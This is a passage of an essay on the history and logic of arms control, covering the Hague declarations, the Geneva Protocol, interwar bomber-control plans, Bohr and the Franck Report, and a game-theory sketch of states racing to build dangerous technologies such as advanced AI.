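# Fear, hope and arms control: why people propose to control catastrophic technologies, from poison gas to AI

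## What arms control is, and how fear and hope enter it

Arms control is cooperation between states, usually rivals, to limit the weapons they make, hold, test or use. Governments have argued over such limits at international conferences since the Hague conference of 1899, at first about weapons like poison gas, then for decades about nuclear weapons, and lately about artificial intelligence. The people who proposed these limits were generally afraid of something, and many also hoped for more than a limit on weapons, in some cases an end to war. Their fears and hopes affected the terms they proposed and who was willing to believe them.

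### Arms control and its neighbours

Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, defines arms control as any agreement among states "to regulate some aspect of their military capability or potential". This covers how many weapons states have, where they place them and how quickly they could use them, and it does not require states to give up weapons. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against missiles but kept the missiles. Larsen adds that an agreement could allow more weapons of some type if the increase made a crisis less likely to turn into a war.

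Disarmament is the removal of a class of weapons, or of all weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. According to Larsen, the United States had concluded that such weapons would not make it safer even if other states kept theirs, which is an unusually easy starting point for a ban. Some treaties fall between arms control and disarmament. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated an entire category of weapon, but as Maurer points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the category was land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and only two countries gave them up.

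International control goes further than either, because a body above states would own or manage the technology. The standard example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international authority over atomic energy, which never took effect.

Non-proliferation means stopping a weapon from spreading to new holders while the present holders keep it. The main example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, the recognised nuclear states promise to pursue disarmament eventually, and all parties may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. *Theoretical foundations*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, says that non-proliferation is always asymmetric, because some states are allowed the weapon and others are not, and that the states denied it tend to resent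 this.

Actual usage is messier than these definitions. The U.S. Code, the collected federal laws, gives "arms control" and "disarmament" a single shared definition, which ranges from inspecting weapons to eliminating them and includes "an effective system of international control". Translation added to the confusion, because the Russian word *kontrol* means checking or counting. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, Soviet diplomats took the Western phrase as a sign that the West wanted to inspect weapons without disarming, and they accepted the wider meaning only after years of debate.

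### What arms control is for

For about a decade after 1945, the United States proposed a series of disarmament schemes. According to Larsen, these produced no tangible result, mainly because the Soviet Union objected to the inspections that the West insisted on. Around 1960 a group of strategists tried a different approach. Its best-known statement is *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. The passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) bases all three on the observation that enemies also share interests, starting with avoiding "a war that neither side wants".

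Two states can end up in a war that neither wants because each fears that the other will strike first. In 1958 Schelling compared the problem to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, so shooting first looks like self-defence. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, describes the same problem with missiles. If striking first brings a large advantage and war looks likely, even a peaceful government has a reason to attack, because it expects the enemy to attack if it waits. The remedy is to reduce the advantage of striking first. Missiles in submarines are better for this than missiles in fixed silos because they are harder for an enemy to find and target.

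The three aims can conflict. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, Schelling noted that the new kind of arms control might cost money rather than save it. He also argued that weapons able to kill civilians but unable to destroy the other side's missiles had a certain virtue, since they tempt nobody to strike first. So a measure can make war less likely but more horrible. Larsen reports that most analysts put preventing war first. People who wanted the weapons gone disliked this, and many of them regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause.

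Schelling also denied that any of this required trust. His example was the pause in nuclear testing under way as he wrote. Both sides seemed to be holding back without a treaty or inspections, and he thought each would probably resume if the other did. He admitted that nobody could be sure the Soviet Union was keeping to the pause.

### Three fears

Someone who talks about "the danger of nuclear weapons" may have any of three different fears in mind.

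Fear of the technology itself is fear of what it will do no matter who has it, by accident as much as by intent. Schelling wrote that the Americans and the Russians were both "trapped by our military technology". Jervis quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger, who wrote that President Kennedy's urgency near the end of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came from fear "not of Khrushchev's intention, but human error". Kennedy was right to worry about error, because a local Soviet officer had shot down an American U-2 aircraft over Cuba against Moscow's wishes.

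A state that fears a rival, by contrast, might accept or even welcome the same weapon in its own hands, and its fear leads to a different sort of proposal. Maurer describes negotiations whose purpose is "advantage", in which a state tries to keep a dangerous rival weaker than itself. He cites the ten-to-six ratio in naval strength that the United States and Britain imposed on Japan between the world wars. He does not dismiss this as cynicism. If some states are more prone to start wars, keeping them weaker may prevent one.

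Fear of spread is the fear that others will acquire a weapon. Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 states could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine have them. *Theoretical foundations* credits the NPT with the difference. That may well be right, but Kennedy's estimate could also have been too high from the start. When a warning prompts governments to act, it is very hard to tell afterwards whether it was accurate.

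One person can hold all of these fears at once, and they may be reasons for opposite actions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the Cold War as its example. People on both sides feared that nuclear weapons could wipe out much of humanity, which looks like a reason to stop building them. But each side also saw the other's arsenal as a threat to its own survival, so both kept building. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) describes much the same situation between the United States and China today, in which both governments recognise the risks of advanced AI but neither will slow down, because each worries that restraint would favour the other.

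What people propose depends on what they fear. Someone who fears the technology should want rules that bind everybody, including their own government. Someone who fears a rival wants rules that bind the rival more tightly, and someone who fears the technology's spread wants rules that bind newcomers. In practice, governments mix these fears. Maurer argues that successful agreements have usually served several purposes, and his main case is the ABM Treaty, which American policymakers supported for quite different reasons. Mixed motives make agreement easier to reach, but they also mean that a state receiving an offer can never be certain which fear is behind it.

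### Apocalyptic and utopian framings

An apocalyptic framing presents a technology as able to end civilisation or humanity unless people act now. A utopian framing presents the technology, or the control of it, as the way to lasting peace or plenty. People can use either one alone. The founders of arms control theory accepted much of the apocalyptic framing. According to Larsen, they thought the threat of nuclear annihilation outweighed any difference of ideology. But their promises were modest, and specialists of their time avoided the word "disarmament" partly because it "smacked of utopianism". The American disarmament campaigner Randall Forsberg used the utopian framing without the apocalyptic one in a Boston Review essay. She called the current risk of major war "negligible" and proposed concerted international action that could turn this into the "permanent abolition of threats of major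 war".

The two framings also combine easily, because the worse a danger is, the more people stand to gain from removing it. Bernard Baruch used both in one sentence when he presented his plan in 1946, telling his audience that they must choose world peace or world destruction.

A group of former American officials made a practical argument for including the hope. In a series of newspaper articles that began in 2007, they called for a world free of nuclear weapons. They wrote, in a passage that Larsen quotes, that people would see the practical steps as neither fair nor urgent without the "bold vision", and would see the vision as unrealistic without the steps. By 2009, two-thirds of the living former US national security advisers and secretaries of state and defense had endorsed the idea, as had President Obama. But Perkovich, writing in *No Losers* after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, notes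 that no state had reduced its deployed nuclear weapons since 2018, when the United States and Russia completed the cuts in their last treaty.

Kritski and Almeida argue for fear instead, drawing on the German philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas held that people can identify the evils they must avoid more easily than the goods they hope to achieve, and concluded that imagining the worst is a sound guide to powerful technology. Kritski and Almeida also claim that fear of catastrophe helped win public support for nuclear arms control. This is plausible, but they offer it as an example and do not test it, and frightened governments can just as well decide to arm, as they did during the Cold War.

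### Design and credibility

The design of a proposal is its terms: what it limits, whom it binds, how the parties check on each other, what happens if one cheats, and how long it lasts. During the Cold War, Larsen writes, people came to expect a formal treaty, a system of inspections and a means of enforcement. The testing pause showed that none of these is strictly necessary, and each has drawbacks. Inspections expose military secrets, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this alone can rule out many agreements that would otherwise suit both sides. The strategist Donald Brennan's sensible test, which Arms Control Wonk reprints, is that a control measure should remove more risk than it introduces.

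A proposal is credible if the people who must accept it believe its account of the danger, trust the good faith of those proposing it, and think its terms can work. Perkovich questions the good faith of both Russia and the United States. Russia cheated on the INF Treaty by deploying a forbidden missile. The United States walked out of the ABM Treaty in 2002 while Russia was complying with it, and many countries now doubt its word. He also says that recent American invitations to China to negotiate often came with terms that Washington knew Beijing would refuse, but that helped win money for new weapons at home. As for workability, he thinks no one can verify a limit on cyber weapons, so the most states can do is promise not to attack certain targets.

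The remaining part, belief in the danger, matters more than it seems to, and a little game theory helps show this.

### An illustration: two states that may build or refrain

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two states each choose whether to build a dangerous technology. If only one builds, it gains *a* = 6 and the other loses *l* = 12. If both build, the advantages mostly cancel and each loses *k* = 2. If neither builds, each gets 0. Each builder also adds a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which both states lose *D* = 1000. The average loss to each state from this risk is therefore *pD* if one builds and 2*pD* if both do.

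Suppose first that the rival refrains. A state that also refrains gets 0, and a state that builds gets *a* − *pD*, so refraining is the best reply when *pD* ≥ *a*, that is, when *pD* is at least 6. Now suppose that the rival builds. Refraining gives −*l* − *pD* and building gives −*k* − 2*pD*, so refraining is the best reply when *pD* ≥ *l* − *k*, which is 10. The quantity *pD* stands for the fear of the technology, and *a* and *l* for the pull of getting ahead and the fear of falling behind. (Fear of spread would enter with a third state, which would add another *p*.)

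| Danger added by each builder | Both refrain | One builds: the builder gets | One builds: the other gets | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.4% | 0 | 2 | −16 | −10 |
| *p* = 0.8% | 0 | −2 | −20 | −18 |
| *p* = 1.2% | 0 | −6 | −24 | −26 |

At *p* = 0.4% both states build. Each does better by building, whether its rival refrains (2 rather than 0) or builds (−10 rather than −16). Both end up with −10, although they would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this picture to people who want their country to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. The paper disputes the picture, arguing that racing raises the risks and makes opponents more likely to race.

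At *p* = 0.8%, a state's best choice depends on whether it trusts the other to refrain. It does better to refrain if the other refrains (0 against −2) and to build if the other builds (−18 against −20). With these numbers, it should refrain if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. At *p* = 1.2%, refraining is better whatever the other state does. A state whose rival builds still does very badly, at −24, but building too would lower this to −26.

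More elaborate models produce the same three regions. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research catches up at its own rate. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms can only race; when it is high, they can only pace themselves; in between, either can happen. Pacing is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their capabilities for a while. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) sorts the choices of two states that could build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly all tasks, by how bad each state believes a catastrophe would be. It also finds cases in which the leading state pauses and the other keeps racing. The models' agreement is some comfort, but their payoffs are all assumptions, and nobody has measured *p*.

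The illustration assumes that each builder adds its own danger, so a state that holds back makes the world slightly safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes instead that, for AGI, one state's waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe. If the danger in the illustration is likewise *p* whether one state builds or two, a state facing a builder loses 12 by refraining and 2 by building, with the same added risk either way. It therefore builds, however large *D* is. Restraint is then possible only if each state trusts the other to refrain, even when both are terrified.

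An agreement could still hold at *p* = 0.4%, where both states are tempted to cheat, if cheating were likely enough to be discovered. Suppose one state builds in secret and the other builds too if it finds out. Discovery then leaves the cheat with −10 instead of 2, so cheating loses on average if the chance of discovery is above one in six. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a much larger model of two countries racing towards advanced AI. Mutual restraint can benefit both even when neither would hold back alone, but the terms have to deter a secret advance. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the assumptions. A mutual pause of 24 months cuts the simulated probability of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the danger ends once the first country reaches advanced AI safely. If the second country still has to go through its own dangerous period, the same pause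 leaves the probability at 79%.

Now suppose the two states disagree about *p*. One believes it is 0.4%, the other believes it is 0.8%, and each knows what the other believes. The sceptical state builds, since at 0.4% building is best whatever its rival does. The worried state would refrain if its rival did too, but it knows its rival will build. By its own estimate it gets −20 if it refrains and −18 if it builds, so it builds as well, while believing that the two of them are now running a 1.6% risk of catastrophe. A disagreement of less than half a percentage point is enough to make both states build, even though neither is reckless by its own estimate or has misread the other's intentions.

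The worried state could try to persuade the sceptic, but a rival's warning is hard to take at face value. A state that came to believe the risk was 1.2% would refrain no matter what, and a rival that privately put it at 0.4% could then build alone and collect its payoff of 2. Each state therefore has a motive to exaggerate the danger to the other, and each knows that the other has the same motive.

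## Gas and bombers: control proposals from 1899 to 1939

Governments were negotiating bans on new weapons almost half a century before the atomic bomb. The early bans concerned poison gas and attack from the air, and their advocates already spoke of both the end of civilisation and lasting peace.

### The Hague declarations

In 1899, delegates from 26 states met at The Hague at Russia's invitation and adopted two declarations about weapons that hardly existed. *Declaration (IV,1)* banned launching explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, which had no time limit, banned the use of projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread harmful gas. These were preventive prohibitions, bans that states agree to before a weapon is in wide use. Each declaration applied only in wars where every belligerent was a party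 to it. Most of the states present signed both, but the United States refused the gas declaration and Britain at first refused both.

The balloon ban was easy to accept because nobody knew what they were giving up. According to *International Aerial Navigation and the Peace Conference*, one of the stated reasons for agreeing to it was that aviation was still undeveloped. The ban expired in 1905. A second Hague conference renewed it in 1907, but aeroplanes had flown by then, and France, Germany and Russia did not join.

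Early in 1912 about two hundred British intellectuals, including Thomas Hardy, Edward Elgar and H. G. Wells, signed an appeal against war in the air. In response, the magazine *Flight* published a story about wise elders who beg the inventor of the stone axe to destroy it "in the name of humanity". As Airminded's *Ban the airship* (2010) explains, the story's point was that the signatories had forgotten human nature.

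Neither declaration restrained anyone much in the First World War. German airships and aeroplanes bombed British towns, and the Allies bombed German ones. The gas declaration did cover the main belligerents, but at Ypres in April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders rather than projectiles, so Germany could claim to have kept to the wording. Britain and France soon used gas too.

### Why the Geneva Protocol banned only use

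After the war, Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician who had helped to design the League of Nations, tried to make the League act against gas. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes the discouraging start. In 1920 Britain asked the League's commission of military officers about gas. The officers replied that gas was cruel, but no crueller than some accepted weapons if armies used it only on soldiers. They also thought a peacetime ban on making gas would not stop its use in war.

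In 1921 Cecil warned that aircraft with poison bombs might soon be able to destroy whole civilian populations. He wanted scientists to publish their discoveries about gas, arguing that no state could then surprise another and gas would be less worth using. The League's committee on intellectual cooperation could not suggest a way to get scientists to do this, so Cecil settled for a survey of what future weapons might do.

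In 1923 Edvard Beneš, the Czechoslovak foreign minister, told the League's Assembly that chemical and germ weapons could "threaten the very existence of mankind and civilisation". The eight scientists who answered the survey were calmer and doubted that germs had much military use, since nobody could control where an epidemic went. But they knew of no good way to protect civilians from gas, and the survey report warned that a country with a large chemical industry could prepare a gas attack in secret. The League never officially released the report, although the purpose of the survey had been publicity.

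By then five powers had signed a treaty against gas in Washington in 1922. Their experts had advised that the only practicable limit was to forbid gas attacks on cities, but the American delegation, under pressure from public opinion, insisted on a complete ban on using gas. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines and would not ratify it.

The Geneva Protocol came out of a 1925 conference on the arms trade, where the American delegate Theodore Burton proposed banning exports of poison gas. Many of these gases had ordinary industrial uses, so a ban would have required a way to tell a weapon from a commercial product. Countries without a chemical industry complained that they would lose their only supply while the producers kept theirs. The Italian general Alberto de Marinis argued that an export ban made sense only if every state also gave up using gas.

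A ban on possession would have treated producers and non-producers alike, but the conference had no mandate for disarmament and no solution to the problem of industrial chemicals. Soviet Russia was also absent, so a state that gave up its gas might have faced one that had not. A ban on use avoided most of these problems. The delegates took the wording of the failed Washington treaty, added germ weapons at Poland's request, and signed the result as a separate protocol.

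The Geneva Protocol took effect in 1928 and works as a contract. If one party uses gas, its victim may reply with gas, and many governments said so explicitly when they ratified. The protocol does not provide for inspections. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), in *Geneva Protocol*, describes the outcome as a no-first-use agreement. A state that relied on such an agreement had good reason to keep some gas so that it could retaliate.

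### "The bomber will always get through"

Cecil's poison bombs were part of a wider theory known as the knock-out blow. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2010) credits the theory's popularity in Britain to articles that Brigadier-General P. R. C. Groves published in *The Times* in 1922. According to the theory, the next war would open with hundreds or thousands of bombers attacking cities with explosives, incendiaries and gas. Casualties might run into the millions, civilian morale would break, and the government would have to surrender within days or weeks.

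British officials reached similar numbers by multiplying the expected tonnage of bombs by the casualties per ton. From a small number of German raids in the First World War, they estimated that each ton would cause about fifty casualties, a third of them deaths. In 1937 they assumed that Germany could drop 600 tons a day for sixty days, or 36,000 tons in total, which would cause 1.8 million casualties, including 600,000 deaths. The result depended almost entirely on the casualty rate, for which there was little evidence.

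Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, gave the theory its slogan in a Commons debate on disarmament. Baldwin (1932), in *A Fear for the Future*, asked his listeners to work out the volume of sky over a large town. Bombers might come in at 20,000 feet or higher, so each sector of the defence would cover from ten to hundreds of cubic miles, perhaps full of cloud. He argued that no country could put up enough fighters to have much chance of finding them. The argument was reasonable in 1932, before radar. Baldwin concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours.

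He did not think this fear would keep the peace. It might deter some people from war, he said, but it was "much more likely to make them want to increase armaments". He did not trust a ban on bombing either, because he thought a desperate country would use any weapon it had. He cited the gas protocol, which had not stopped governments from teaching civilians how to survive gas attacks. He wanted to abolish air forces altogether, if possible, and control civil aviation, though he admitted that nobody knew quite what "international control" meant. The Spectator (1932) complained that he had left both ends of his practical argument unresolved. The slogan became famous later. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) found that the British press of the 1930s did not quote it widely.

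### The French plan and the problem of airliners

The World Disarmament Conference had opened in Geneva that February. Before the general debate began, the French Delegation (1932) proposed a plan, usually named after France's war minister, André Tardieu, that sorted military aircraft by unladen weight. States would hand their heaviest aircraft to the League for an international air force. They could keep medium ones only if they promised to let the League inspect them and borrow them for use against an aggressor. They could use light ones freely. The French left the weight limits blank. A state that suffered an illegal air attack could use everything it had in reply, once it had notified the League.

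The plan also covered airliners, because in 1932 a crew could turn a civil aircraft into a military one by putting weapons on it. If states scrapped their bombers, the country with the most airliners would have the strongest air force. France had Germany in mind, which had one of Europe's largest airlines even though the Treaty of Versailles denied it an air force.

The French solution, set out in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), was for international bodies, which they called air transport unions, to own every large airliner. The unions would choose the routes, license companies to fly them, and divide orders for new aircraft among the member states' factories. The French did not want to limit the size of all airliners, because that would have held back a useful form of transport. They also rejected leaving national airlines alone,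 because air forces would have to keep growing to match them. Countries could still have small civil aircraft, but the French were unsure how to define "small" and conceded that they might have to limit engine power as well as weight.

The League could requisition the unions' aircraft at any time, and member states would promise not to seize them. But the states would still own the airfields. On the first day of a war, the only things stopping a government from seizing the large aircraft on its own soil would be fear of what the League might do and its own promise, which was the kind Baldwin expected to fail.

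There was also some doubt about whether the French were sincere. Davies (2004), in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, quotes Louis Aubert, one of the plan's designers, who privately called its central idea "unreal" except "as a tactic" for winning over public opinion. Davies nevertheless argues that France went on to make more concessions than any other great power, and he criticises the others too. In June 1932 President Hoover proposed to abolish bombers, tanks and other "offensive" weapons, but his plan would have left the American army almost untouched. Britain rejected most of it and wanted to keep bombing for "police" purposes, which in practice meant controlling its colonies and other overseas territories.

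In February 1933 the British proposed to abolish military aviation and put civil aviation under international control. According to the press report *Regulation of Aviation*, the American delegate replied that his country's geographical position made such control neither feasible nor desirable for the United States. A British draft treaty the next month again exempted police bombing, and Foreign Office officials regarded the draft as a show for the public at home. Germany, now under Hitler, left the conference for good in October. The conference broke up in June 1934 without a treaty.

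### Machines of peace

Many supporters of these plans were hopeful about aircraft as well as afraid of them. Zaidi (2021), in *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, shows that internationalists in Britain and the United States believed aviation was already drawing nations together through trade and travel, and that an international body could speed this up. The same body would use bombers to enforce the law. Zaidi argues that the plans owed as much to national enthusiasm for aviation as to fear of bombing.

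The most confident advocates of an international air force said it could end war. In 1927 the psychologist William McDougall proposed that nations disband their air forces and replace them with one small international force. In a passage that Holman quotes, McDougall wrote that resistance to this force would be hopeless and that the force "might initiate an era of universal peace". Time magazine reported a wealthy American aviator's plan to give the League volunteer pilots, ready to bomb the capital of any country that started a war. Supporters of such schemes called this policing, although for the people bombed it might have been no different from war.

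Others had hoped that terrible weapons would end war without any international body. Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner in the 1890s that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses. He thought civilised nations would recoil and disband their troops once two armies could annihilate each other in a second.

H. G. Wells was less optimistic about the recoil. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), scientists learn to release the energy of the atom, and governments use it to make what Wells called "atomic bombs". The surviving leaders meet in the Swiss village of Brissago and form a world government only after a war has destroyed most of the world's great cities. The new government takes control of atomic energy, and an age of plenty follows. A Balkan king hides some bombs and tries to seize power, but the government hunts him down.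 The book contains most of the later arguments about nuclear weapons, including the threat to civilisation and the problem of hidden stockpiles. The campaigners of the 1930s were trying to establish a world government before such a catastrophe happened.

### What the war of 1939–45 showed

The war did not open with a knock-out blow. Germany began its sustained bombing of London only in September 1940. Baldwin's argument had depended on fighters having to search the sky for bombers, but by then Britain could use radar to direct its fighters. Heavy daytime losses led Germany to switch mainly to night raids. Many bombers still got through, and no country found a way to stop them all.

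The casualty forecasts were badly wrong. Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war, a tenth of the number officials had expected to die in the first sixty days. It killed several hundred thousand people in Germany, which fought on until Allied armies overran it. The forecasts had done some harm before the war, because fear of bombing was one reason British ministers gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938. That fear restrained Britain much more than Germany, whereas Nobel had expected dread of new weapons to restrain everyone.

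The French had been right to worry about airliners, at least for a few years. The German aircraft that bombed the Spanish town of Guernica in 1937 included Junkers 52s, a type that Lufthansa used as an airliner. By 1940 purpose-built bombers were so much better that converted airliners mattered far less.

The Geneva Protocol did better than Baldwin had predicted. Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale in its death camps, but neither Germany nor the Allies used gas on the battlefields of Europe, although both sides had large stocks. Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, when both countries were parties to the protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas and germs in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate in kind. The ban seems to have held where the other side could retaliate, which suggests that the stocks it allowed states to keep did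 at least as much to prevent gas warfare as the promise not to use gas.

The threat of retaliation did not protect cities from ordinary bombs. In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany all agreed, if their enemies did the same. Germany was already bombing Warsaw, and within about a year Britain and Germany were bombing each other's cities. One likely reason for the difference is that any use of gas is unmistakable, whereas an attack on a factory can easily become an attack on the town around it. Baldwin had made this point about factories in 1932, when he said that bombing of civilians would never stop while munitions works were targets.

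Supporters of an international air force revived the idea during the war. Under Article 45 of the United Nations Charter, members are to keep national air force contingents ready for joint action, but, as Zaidi notes, no UN air force ever came into being. After August 1945 the internationalists turned to atomic energy and made many of the same proposals.

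## The atomic scientists' warnings, 1944–1949

The scientists who built the atomic bomb were the first people to campaign for its control. They began in private, more than a year before the bomb existed, by urging the American and British governments to talk to the Soviet Union. After Hiroshima they openly set out to frighten the public.

### Bohr's case for telling Stalin

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, described Bohr's ideas in a 1964 talk, which Meade (2023) reproduces in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Bohr's first serious question on arriving at Los Alamos was whether the bomb would be "really big enough". He expected it to make war much less tolerable and wanted to be sure it would be powerful enough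 to do so.

Bohr put his case to President Roosevelt in a memorandum of July 1944, which he made public six years later by quoting it in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He argued that the American lead would not last, because the project had turned out smaller than expected and scientists kept finding easier ways to produce the explosive material. Other countries would follow, and any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". To prevent a secret race, governments would have to open their laboratories, industries and military preparations to each other. Bohr knew that they would normally refuse, but he hoped that the scale of the danger, and the value of a guarantee of common security, would persuade them to agree this time. He thought the habit of openness could then improve relations on everything else.

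He also thought the approach to the Soviet Union had to come while it was still an ally and before anyone had a bomb. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he warned that a later offer might look like "an attempt at coercion in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce". He wanted governments to begin by asking each other what they would do if the prospects that physicists everywhere already knew about came true. They could then judge each other's sincerity by the concessions each would make. He did not want to hand over designs, but the Soviet Union would be offered a share in the atomic industry.

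The plan asked the most of the Soviet Union, the government least likely to agree to it. According to Meade's transcript, Bohr understood that openness would be very hard for the Soviet Union. He hoped that treating the country as a partner might change its policy as a whole.

Bohr met Churchill in the spring of 1944, but the meeting went badly and he hardly got to speak. Roosevelt gave him a long and friendly hearing in August. But in September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and their *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the project. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he was not leaking information to the Russians.

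Oppenheimer blamed this largely on a misunderstanding, since Bohr had wanted a confidential approach to Stalin, not a public announcement. The misunderstanding was real but probably not decisive. The copy that Churchill sent with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* shows that the two leaders also agreed to go on developing atomic energy together after the war "for military and commercial purposes". They wanted to keep their lead and would very likely have turned down Bohr's actual proposal. Soviet spies inside the project were already reporting to Moscow, so the secrecy was failing against the government it was mainly aimed at.

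Oppenheimer said that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope" that Stalin would have accepted. He still thought the attempt would have done Americans good by ridding them of their delusions about what secrecy could achieve.

### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago sent the government a secret report on the bomb's political consequences. Their chairman, the physicist James Franck, had served in Germany's gas-warfare unit in the First World War and later fled the Nazis. The Russian-born chemist Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the report. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, wrote that they were among the few who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", and that this obliged them to speak.

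The committee first argued that secrecy would not preserve the American lead for long. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. After the war, the project's own scientists would scatter to universities and continue working on related problems. Cornering the world's uranium would not help either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was bound to have some. The committee guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, almost exactly four years after Hiroshima.

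The committee next considered winning the race by building more and better bombs. It thought this would not make the country safe, because an enemy who expected to be outgunned would be more tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities in advance. Schelling later illustrated a similar problem with his armed householder and burglar. The committee also doubted that the threat of retaliation would protect the United States, since American bombers would have to cross great distances to reach an enemy whose industry was spread out. That worry was fair in 1945, but it applies much less to missiles in submarines.

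Without an agreement, the only protection they could think of was to break up America's cities. Ten tons of atomic explosive, they calculated, could destroy at least 500 square miles. If the government spread people and factories so thinly that no 500 square miles were worth attacking, an attack would not pay. They admitted that the difficulties were staggering. (They also put the area of the United States at six million square miles, roughly twice the real figure, which made the idea look easier than it was.)

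That left international control, which the committee linked to the pending decision on whether to use the bomb on Japan. It assumed that every government would want to prevent nuclear war, so only distrust could prevent an agreement. A country that had secretly built the bomb and used it without warning would find it very hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then say that it had such a weapon and had chosen not to use it. If Japan still refused to surrender after an ultimatum, and if the United Nations and the American public approved, the bomb might then be used against Japan.

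Franck and his colleagues also argued that even if international control was hopeless and a race was certain, the United States should delay the first explosion for as long as it could. The race would start in earnest the morning after that explosion, and the delay would give the country time to build up its lead. They acknowledged that Congress might not go on paying for a weapon nobody had seen, and that if information leaked in the meantime, the country could lose its lead by waiting.

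The committee suggested two ways to enforce an agreement. An international board could ration uranium ore, giving each country too little to make bombs. This was simple, but it would also rule out nuclear power. Or the board could let countries use as much ore as they liked and account for every pound, which required more trust. A country with a large stock of purified material could then leave the agreement and make bombs quickly. To slow it down, the committee mentioned a proposal to dilute the material with other isotopes, so that it would work in a power plant but not in a bomb. The committee thought a country would need two or three years to develop a way to purify it again. It insisted that "no paper agreement" could be enough, whereas the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had no means of enforcement.

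Poison gas gave the committee one hopeful precedent. The United States had large stocks of it, and polls suggested that Americans would object to using it on Japan even to shorten the war. The committee thought that an informed public might feel the same about atomic bombs. They were wrong, at least at first. In an August 1945 Gallup poll, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan.

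The report had little effect. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and his advisers, including Oppenheimer, found it unpersuasive. Army censors inked out parts of the text. A panel of scientists that included Oppenheimer did recommend telling the allies about the bomb before using it, and Stimson's committee agreed. But Bohr's proposal was reduced to a remark at the Potsdam conference in July, when President Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned a new and quite powerful weapon that he was thinking of using against Japan.

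### "I write this to frighten you"

The public feared the atomic bomb from the start. Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* recounts that on the day of Hiroshima, a radio broadcaster told listeners that for all anyone knew "we have created a Frankenstein". The scientists kept this fear going and attached a demand to it. By the end of 1945 they had founded several organisations, including the Federation of American Scientists, and a newsletter in Chicago, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, with Rabinowitch as an editor.

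The historian Paul Boyer gives the fullest account of their strategy in *Fallout* (1998), which describes how they deliberately calculated that mass fear would produce a mass demand to abolish atomic weapons. The campaigners hardly hid this. The chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article in January 1946, "I write this to frighten you. I'm a frightened man, myself." The office manager of the Chicago group advised one speaker to scare his audience a little and "incidentally give them some scientific background". A radio programme that year described an atomic attack on Chicago after which troops closed the city and left the dead unburied.

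Editors wanted the same material. In 1947 *Reader's Digest* ran a story about an imaginary disaster in which radioactive mist leaves 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing. An editor there asked Oppenheimer to help with a similar article and promised to stay within facts "which are true or which could be true", which still allowed speculation.

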